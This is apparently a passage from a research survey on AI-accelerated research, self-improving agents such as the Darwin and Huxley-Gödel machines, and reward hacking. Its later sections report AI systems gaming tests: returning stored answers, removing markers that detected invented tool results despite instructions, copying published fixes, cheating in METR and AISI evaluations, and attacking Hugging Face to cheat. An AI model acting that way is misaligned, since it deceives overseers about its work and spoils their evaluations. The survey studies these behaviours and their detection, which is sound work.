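Kwa (2026) estimates the effect from code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, and every model Kwa tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many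 lines for the same job, the estimate drops to 2.0. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will soon fully automate AI research. Davidson sees only moderate support for the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That would require better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to raise total research effort, and the effort to produce better AI, all strongly enough for the loop to speed up without extra compute.

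A doubling of the pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already cancels out the benefit of extra labour, but the shortage could still become a serious limit later. Davidson also points out that the acceleration needs explaining even if AI supplied little of the extra labour. In that case, research effort must be producing more progress than people had thought, which also strengthens the loop.

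### Better records

Some of these disagreements persist because companies didn't collect the right data before AI changed the work. Surveys are the easiest to fix. METR recommended larger samples, better wording and more detailed answer options. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its survey question and how long staff spent answering, and to state its own view using a precise definition. Redwood also suggested leaving such surveys out of safety documents if Anthropic doesn't find them informative.

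Companies could also record how researchers divide their time, how spending splits between staff and computing, and how much AI-written work a person checks before use. These records don't depend on anyone's impression of being faster. For instance, timesheets from before and after a new model arrives would show whether people spend the hours they save on designing experiments or on correcting the model's mistakes.

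A fixed list of research tasks would make such records comparable over time. Suppose that coding once took up 40% of research work, and that AI can do 90% of the coding and 5% of everything else, or 39% of the total. If the company then writes eight times as much code because code takes less effort to produce, AI's share rises to 77%, measured by how long the work would have taken people, even though AI hasn't improved at any task. Weighting each task by its original share of the work would keep the figure at 39% until the models' abilities changed. Publishing a second figure with current weights would show how much the mix of work had changed.

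## How does a self-improving system decide which changes to keep?

A self-improving system needs a rule for deciding which of its proposed changes to keep. A rule that is too strict will reject useful changes, and one that is too lax will accept harmful changes that become the starting point for later ones.

### Proving that a rewrite helps

The Gödel machine has the strictest rule. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with one part that deals with the world and another that searches for proofs about the program itself. The search tries out possible rewrites and proofs until it can prove, for some rewrite, that:

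expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of carrying on unchanged

If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps looking for better rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than carrying on therefore also shows that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile, which stops the machine from accepting a small gain that would prevent a larger one later.

The proof depends on axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. If the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the old one. It also has to ignore improvements that it can't prove are useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies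 that some of these may exist even with unlimited computing power.

Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is clearly worth the time it takes to make the edit. But to prove that a file-search tool would help a coding agent, the system would need a mathematical account of how a language model with billions of weights will use the tool on tasks it hasn't seen yet. The only practical way to find out whether the tool helps is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

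### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, using a benchmark score in place of the proof. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's record of a task and proposes one general improvement.
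3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. Only top scorers go on to a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Admission to the archive is surprisingly lenient, since a child doesn't have to beat its parent. About half the children qualified in the main experiment. Scores matter mostly for the choice of parent, where each agent gets a weight:

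weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. Here is an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Decent but untried | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| Weak and untried | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

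Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the results are now more useful as evidence about the method than as a measure of what AI can do.

The archive seems to have been important. On SWE-bench, a version that always built on its latest agent reached only 23%, and one that always built on the best scorer reached 39.7%. The winning agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have rejected both. A version in which the original agent did all the editing reached 39%, which suggests that the agents also got better at editing themselves. But the full system cost about $22,000 per run,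 compared with about $10,000 for the versions without an archive or without self-editing, so part of its advantage may have come from extra spending.

Some of the measured gain was also luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared, as one would expect from regressional Goodhart. The remaining gains did not always carry over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%, but the best Polyglot agent, found with o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each.

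### Good scorers can be poor parents

An agent's score measures how well it does its tasks, not how good its descendants will be. One agent might score well because of a rule about a common type of bug, which won't help it rewrite its own code, while a weaker agent might have just gained a better file editor that makes every later edit more reliable. The score is also noisy when it comes from only a few dozen tasks.

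*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch by correlating agents' scores with the best average score among their descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, a similar system that always builds on its highest-scoring agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by *clade metaproductivity* instead. A clade is a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, and the machine takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley. It estimates an agent's metaproductivity by pooling test results across the clade:

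estimate = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants / tests taken by the agent and all its descendants

In this invented tree, each agent has taken 20 tests:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by its clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 8 of 20 (40%) | 75 of 140 (54%) |
| A | Start | 14 of 20 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| A1 | A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| A2 | A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
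| B | Start | 13 of 20 (65%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| B1 | B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| B2 | B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

A rule that picks the highest scorer chooses A. The pooled rule chooses B, because B's children kept most of its ability while A's children did no better than the starting agent. Perhaps A was lucky, or perhaps it edits its own code badly, but either would be a reason to look elsewhere. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would choose B1 or B2 about 55% of the time, because they have no children yet.)

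The real system draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent, based on its clade's passes and failures, and picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. Agents with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so they still sometimes get picked. The system also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

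After Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the comparison circular, the pooled estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on the SWE-bench tasks. This correlation gives more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights it fell to 0.51, not far above the older systems' 0.41 and 0.44, although the pooled estimate's unweighted advantage on Polyglot was large. Pooling can't help with a new agent, because the agent's estimate is just its own score until it has children.

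Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found one that solved 34. The best agents found by the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA solved 32 and 30. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of the difference comes from running edits and tests in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so most of the gain carried over.

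Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The true value is the expected score of the clade's best agent at the end of the search. The estimate is an average over the agents tested so far, so a clade with one excellent agent and nine poor ones could look worse than it is. The proof also assumes that finding proofs uses no resources and that an agent's expected result on a task never depends on earlier events. The theorem is a good reason to try to estimate clade metaproductivity, but it doesn't guarantee that decisions based on the estimate will be good.

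### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't change the step that turns test records into a proposed improvement. That step is designed for coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. The same approach wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, because getting better at poetry wouldn't make it better at editing its own code.

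In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a hyperagent is an editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the experiments, the meta agents added tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory of what had gone wrong. One note recorded that the latest version of a paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The next edit gave the reviewer clearer grounds for rejection.

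The best hyperagents predicted conferences' accept-or-reject decisions with a median accuracy of 71% on held-out papers. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after people had rewritten its improvement step for the task, but the difference between the two systems wasn't statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format, so the rise from 0% to 71% greatly overstates the improvement.

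A better test of the idea is whether a meta agent can help with a task it hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them improve an agent that grades mathematical proofs. In 50 rounds, the agent's score rose from 0 to 0.63, while the original meta agent didn't improve it at all. Transferring only the task agent gave a gain of 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the meta agent, though here too some of the gain came from learning the answer format. When the whole system, called a hyperagent, could keep changing for 200 rounds, starting with a transferred one led to a score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 from scratch. This difference could be chance, so transfer may speed up early progress without improving the final result.

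Hyperagents still can't change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also couldn't change the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

### Requiring a confidence test

A system with an archive can tolerate some bad luck, because it can always return to an older agent. Mistakes matter more in a system that has one current version and replaces it whenever it accepts a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a system accept a change only after a statistical test.

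The system first uses development data to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on freshly drawn tests. One simple method is to count only the tests that exactly one of the two versions passes. If the candidate is no better, it should pass at most half of these on average. If it passes 15 out of 20, that is decent evidence that it is better, because a fair coin flipped 20 times would land heads at least 15 times only about 2.1% of the time.

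A 5% limit on each test would be too generous in a long run. If the system tried 40 useless changes and each had a 5% chance of passing, it would accept at least one about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95^40). The *Statistical Gödel Machine* therefore treats the 5% as a budget for the whole run. One way to spend it is to give attempt number k this share:

allowed error = 5% / (k × (k + 1))

The shares always add up to less than 5%, however long the run lasts. Each term 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first n terms add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is less than 1. The chance of at least one mistake can't be greater than the sum of the chances of each mistake, so it stays below 5% even if later proposals depend on earlier results.

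There are other ways to divide the budget. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) halves the share with every attempt, and equal shares work if the number of attempts is known in advance:

| Attempt | 5% / (k × (k + 1)) | Halving each time | Ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
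| 11 | 0.038% | 0.002% | none left |

Under the first schedule, the candidate that won 15 out of 20 would pass if it were the first attempt but fail if it were the second. Failed attempts also use up the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which applies a similar budget to AI-proposed changes in formal specifications, also requires the system to commit to a candidate before seeing any results from the confirming tests. The guarantee then holds regardless of how the AI proposing the changes works or was trained.

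Wu and colleagues tried their method on an image classifier, with 25,000 confirming tests per attempt. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right, so the system accepted it. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points better on the development data, but in the confirming tests it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. The rule worked as it should both times, but two attempts are too few to measure its error rate.

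The *Statistical Gödel Machine* was also tested in simpler simulations to measure error rates. In one, the system chose settings for a numerical calculation. A rule that accepted any change that looked better on eight tests accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The *Statistical Gödel Machine* accepted none and ended with slightly better settings, but it used about nine times as many tests. However, a 5% error limit on each test, with no overall error budget, also let through no bad changes and used fewer tests. In a second set of simulations, the overall budget reduced mistakes from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the system missed more of the useful changes.

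Because the budget shrinks, later changes need stronger evidence. In one of the simulated settings, a useful change of moderate size had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance on the tenth attempt. With a simple statistical test that works for any score between 0 and 1, about 2,000 paired comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a ten-point improvement on the first attempt, and about 3,300 are enough on the tenth. More efficient tests often need fewer, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a broader system around this kind of test but leaves the test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

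Asking for less evidence is also risky. If each update only has to be not much worse than the last, quality can gradually decline, a point Wu and colleagues credit to earlier work by Feng and colleagues on updates to medical prediction software. Ten updates that each lose half a point would together lose five points, though each might pass.

An average can also hide damage to tasks that a change wasn't meant to affect. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) splits the test suite into two parts, requires a minimum gain on one, and limits how much results may change on the other. Suppose the first part contains 20% of the tasks, and its measured gain could be off by two points. Results on the other 80% are allowed to change by one point on average, and that measurement could be off by half a point. The required gain is then 2 + 4 × (1 + 0.5) = 8 points, because the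 second part has four times as many tasks. A change that passes is truly better on this suite as long as the measurement errors stay within those margins.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

All these rules assume that the system can't influence its evaluator. The Gödel machine's usual utility function adds up reward signals from outside the machine. If the machine could prove that taking control of those signals would bring it more reward, the proof would meet the requirement for a rewrite.

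Choosing parents by score has the same weakness, and pooling could make it worse. If an agent found a way to alter its test results, its descendants could inherit the trick. The family would then have a high pooled success rate, and the search would keep choosing parents from it. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine aren't supposed to edit their tests, but the language model that proposes improvements sees the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers, though in a separate experiment an agent gamed its evaluation.

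Confidence tests protect against lucky results but not against a faulty evaluator. In the earlier example with 100 programming tests, the agent that learned the leap-year mistake would win all ten tests on which its result differed from the previous version's. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, so the *Statistical Gödel Machine*'s schedule would accept this harmful change on any of the first six attempts. More tests with the same fault would increase the statistical confidence in the wrong decision.

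Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the confirming data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't change. Reusing the same confirming tests can still gradually make them less reliable. Sengupta adds that when a system produces its own evaluator, the mathematical guarantees no longer apply, although the system may still work well. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where graders change along with the agents they grade, a change that passed under one grader would need new evidence under the next.

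## How do AI systems game the tests that select them?

A self-improving system keeps the versions that score well, whatever the reason. Suppose one candidate in 50 contains a shortcut that outscores all candidates that do the task as intended. A search through ten candidates will find such a shortcut about 18% of the time, and a search through 100 will find one about 87% of the time. The model that writes the candidates is equally likely to include a shortcut in each one in both cases, but the longer search tries more of them.

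*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the tests that the agent could see and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose a later candidate that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

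Training selects in a similar way, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The AI judge used in training gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively. This seems unplanned. Training can also spread test exploits in this way. In a separate benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

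### When an agent gains by changing its reward

An agent that plans ahead may also have a reason to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. The *reward function* is the program that turns the state of the world into the number the agent maximises. Two kinds of agent add up future rewards differently:

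standard agent: R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

current-reward agent: R(S₁; Θ₀) + R(S₂; Θ₀) + R(S₃; Θ₀) + …

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are future states of the world, Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ are the reward functions in force at those times, and Θ₀ is the current reward function. The standard agent can raise its total reward by improving the world or by changing the reward function. The current-reward agent evaluates every future state with Θ₀, so switching later to a function that gives higher rewards adds nothing to its total. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

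Suppose a coding agent will write 100 more programs. It earns a point for each correct one and expects to get 70 right. It could also edit its reward function to give a point for every program, after which its later versions would stop trying and get only ten right. (All these numbers are invented.)

| How the agent judges the edit | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of editing it | Result |
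|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | 70 | 100 | Edits the function |
| By today's function, predicting how the edit will change its later behaviour | 70 | 10 | Protects the function |
| By today's function, planning as if it will keep today's goal | 70 | 70 | Has no reason to edit or protect it |

The protective agent will protect its reward function even when the function is wrong, so it is less safe than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small simulated world where the user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. The standard agent alters the function so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, and collects both. The protective agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The agent that plans as if its goal will never change walks past the user, receives the correction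 and gathers diamonds. This last agent is the better choice when developers expect to repair the evaluator, but it does not protect a good function from accidental damage.

These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If customers paid more for software with a high score, for example, editing the function could bring benefits even when judged by the current function. The results also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force. The result for the protective agent further assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

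Even if all of this holds, the agent may still gain by falsifying the reward function's inputs. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. A car that believes it hasn't arrived would then get no reward. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are numbers inside a neural network.

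The theory also covers only actions that an agent has reason to plan, so it doesn't rule out a search selecting an agent that tampered by accident.

### Gains that disappear outside the test

Agents can game an evaluator with no access to it beyond the scores. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the SpecBench team's study for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often gains on a proxy test fail to carry over. Each agent spent 100 steps improving a program, and a search kept building on versions that did well on a low-compute public test. The researchers then ran a more realistic private test and counted a run as reward hacking if the public result improved and the private one didn't.

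The first setting had 43 tasks on speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU. The public test timed the kernel alone, while the private test measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel installed. The second setting had ten algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing, with a limited set of public test cases and a larger private set.

Across all configurations, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs counted as reward hacking. Without any countermeasure, the rates on kernels were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The order was reversed on algorithms, where Claude had the lowest rate at 33.3% and GPT the highest at 55.7%.

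The other four configurations added *retrospection*, in which the agent reviews its own history for signs that it is exploiting the test:

| When the agent reviews its work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
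| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after each improvement cut the kernel rate by 19 points and raised the algorithm rate by 21. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when 10% and 20% do not. With only ten algorithm problems, a few unusual ones could also change the algorithm rate a lot. Retrospection may be useful, but these results don't show how to set it up for a new task.

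Longer searches made the problem worse. On kernel tasks, the share with a gain on the public test exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. The abstract calls this difference the hacking rate. The search probably found most of the real improvements early, and later steps found changes that raised only the public test score.

The 73.8% isn't a rate of cheating, though, because it can include honest speedups too small to measure reliably. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast, so the whole job runs about 1% faster. If the private measurement is typically off by 1%, it will show no gain about 16% of the time, and the study would count that as reward hacking. Some of the changes were much worse, such as switching off part of the calculation that training needs, but the rate doesn't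 distinguish these from honest speedups that the measurement missed.

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them game tests more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive agents from a self-improving lineage on 38 kernel tasks that had played no part in selection. The share of tasks with reward hacking fell along the lineage, even though the selection score had never measured reward hacking. Each task counts for 2.6 percentage points, and the experiment doesn't identify which edits caused the fall. Perhaps habits that help an agent do better research, such as checking results more carefully, also make it game tests less.

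### Looking for the answers

An agent with broad access to a computer can search for the answers or for weaknesses in the grading program. In 2025, METR reported that frontier models often did this on RE-Bench, especially OpenAI's o3. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* identifies speeding up a fine-tuning script as the most hackable task. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested five models on a separate set of tasks and also found that o3 gamed them by far the most, often despite instructions not to.

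Asking models not to cheat had little effect. Rogero reproduces METR's results for several versions of the same instructions. The original version led to reward hacking in 80% of attempts, and so did one that said "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% with a request not to reward hack and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended. The round numbers suggest that METR made 20 attempts with each version. If so, 70% and 95% are only five attempts apart, which is too small a difference to conclude that the last request backfired.

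By 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil some measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

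| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the estimates robust and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model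 wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it tested. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to break into simulated computer systems while obeying rules about which systems and methods were off limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. An AI monitor detected the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests, came second in AISI's with 12.6%. A model's cheating rate evidently depends a good deal on the tasks and instructions, so it can't be treated as a fixed trait.

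AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests in stronger models. But a stronger model's rare cheating may do more harm. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. They had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months before that. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it found and continued training. Rogero argues that training during this period rewarded the models for finding exploits together, which would be the same kind of selection that produced the goblins.

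### Removing the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that these agents sometimes only pretended to run tests on their code. An agent would write an imitation of the test program's output, which became part of the record it was working from. At that stage the imitation mainly misled the agent itself, which later took it as proof that its code worked.

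The researchers then tried to get the system to stop inventing tool results. They added markers to tool use, wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect invented results, and asked the system to improve its score. Many of the resulting agents addressed the problem, but some removed the markers instead, despite an explicit instruction not to, and one of these got a perfect score.

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this agent tampered with the input to the reward function. The function still worked as written, so locking its file wouldn't have helped. The markers were in code the agent could edit, so it controlled the evidence about its own behaviour. Sakana AI caught the change because the system records every edit. Someone who looked only at the scores would have picked this agent as the best. Sakana AI doesn't report how often such cases occur, so they show only that a self-improving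 system can find this kind of exploit.

### Pushing a proxy too far

Removing the markers raised the score in a single jump. When the evaluator is a learned model, the score usually diverges from true quality more gradually. Developers often train a *reward model*, an AI judge that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise a chatbot to score highly on it. True quality can rise, peak and then fall while the score keeps climbing, a pattern called the *overoptimisation curve*.

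In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a chatbot's true quality changes as it is optimised against a proxy reward model. Collecting human ratings at every point would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained the proxy models on its preferences. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, K, which describes how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the original model's. True quality, as judged by the gold model, first rose with the square root of K and later stalled or fell.

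When the proxy picks the best of N answers, the usual measure is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. A simple formula with the right shape is true gain = √K − 0.2K, where the 0.2 is invented:

| Answers to choose from | K | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

In this example, choosing among ten answers already gives 72% of the largest possible gain, so stopping early loses little. Continuing past the peak wastes computing power and makes the answers worse. A self-improving system that keeps the same learned judge for many rounds could pass the peak even if each round makes only a small change, because the changes add up.

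More recent work helps to locate the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. Their theory is that the achievable gain grows with:

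√(the smaller of log M and K)

The formula implies that optimisation helps until K is about as large as log M, where M is the number of comparisons. After that, the proxy provides no more useful information. The measured peaks fitted the formula well, although for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

If the formula is right, extra data raises the peak very slowly. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about a quarter. So a developer who collects ten times as many human ratings can't expect to optimise ten times as hard. But these experiments only involved choosing among existing answers, and they used another AI model in place of human raters. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual training for later.

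*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model through training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Any early rise in quality must therefore have come before step 15. In a final comparison on 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so part of the lost accuracy may come from questions that the model avoided answering.

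The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in chatbots trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Gaming, overfitting and faulty tests

A high score with disappointing results can have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one it is. An honest program may simply fit the visible tests better than the real task. An agent may have cheated. Or the tests may be wrong, as with the leap-year mistake. Investigators need different evidence for each:

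| What happened | Typical result on sound hidden tests | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest overfitting | Lower | The code attempts the whole task, and the logs show no forbidden access |
| Stored test answers | Close to zero | The code treats the visible test inputs as special cases |
| Evaluator tampering | Lower than the reported score | File logs, and a score from a trusted copy of the evaluator |
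| Copying a published solution | Often high | Logs of searches and downloads |
| Faulty visible tests | Can be higher or lower | An independent solution that someone has checked by hand |

A gap between visible and hidden test results doesn't alone show whether a system exploited the tests deliberately. Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking, but when they read the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't use columns that another part had created. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this failure as deliberate.

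SpecBench also tests a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Nobody used SpecBench to develop this compiler, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The large test suite used in its development contained only valid programs. A gap of that size can therefore appear without any attempt to game the visible tests.

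Changing the visible tests can also help diagnose the cause of a gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to nine, so the agents could evidently combine features when the visible tests covered it. On the compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, which suggests that combining the features was too hard for the agents.

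Copied solutions can get past hidden tests because the copied code is usually correct. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug and instead fetched the published fix. Rogero recounts that the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a similar benchmark, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can work out a repair, it fails to do so when the model copies one, even though an ordinary programmer might be praised for doing the same.

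Logs are most useful for detecting tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) records file access and compares the agent's reported result with a trusted reference score to distinguish changes to the evaluator from leaks of test data into training. AI judges can also read code for signs of gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a judge highly effective in unambiguous cases and saw little further benefit from hidden tests. SpecBench relies on hidden tests because most of the failures it finds come from poor design, and a judge looking for cheating might find nothing wrong with them.

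The agent's own account is weaker evidence. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time when asked, and they often hadn't mentioned cheating in their written reasoning. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. On another benchmark, which Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit justification. Reading the reasoning can therefore catch many cases, but a model may have cheated even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. METR has asked its AI monitor for a cheating score from 0 to 10 and exact quotations, so that a person can check the accusation.

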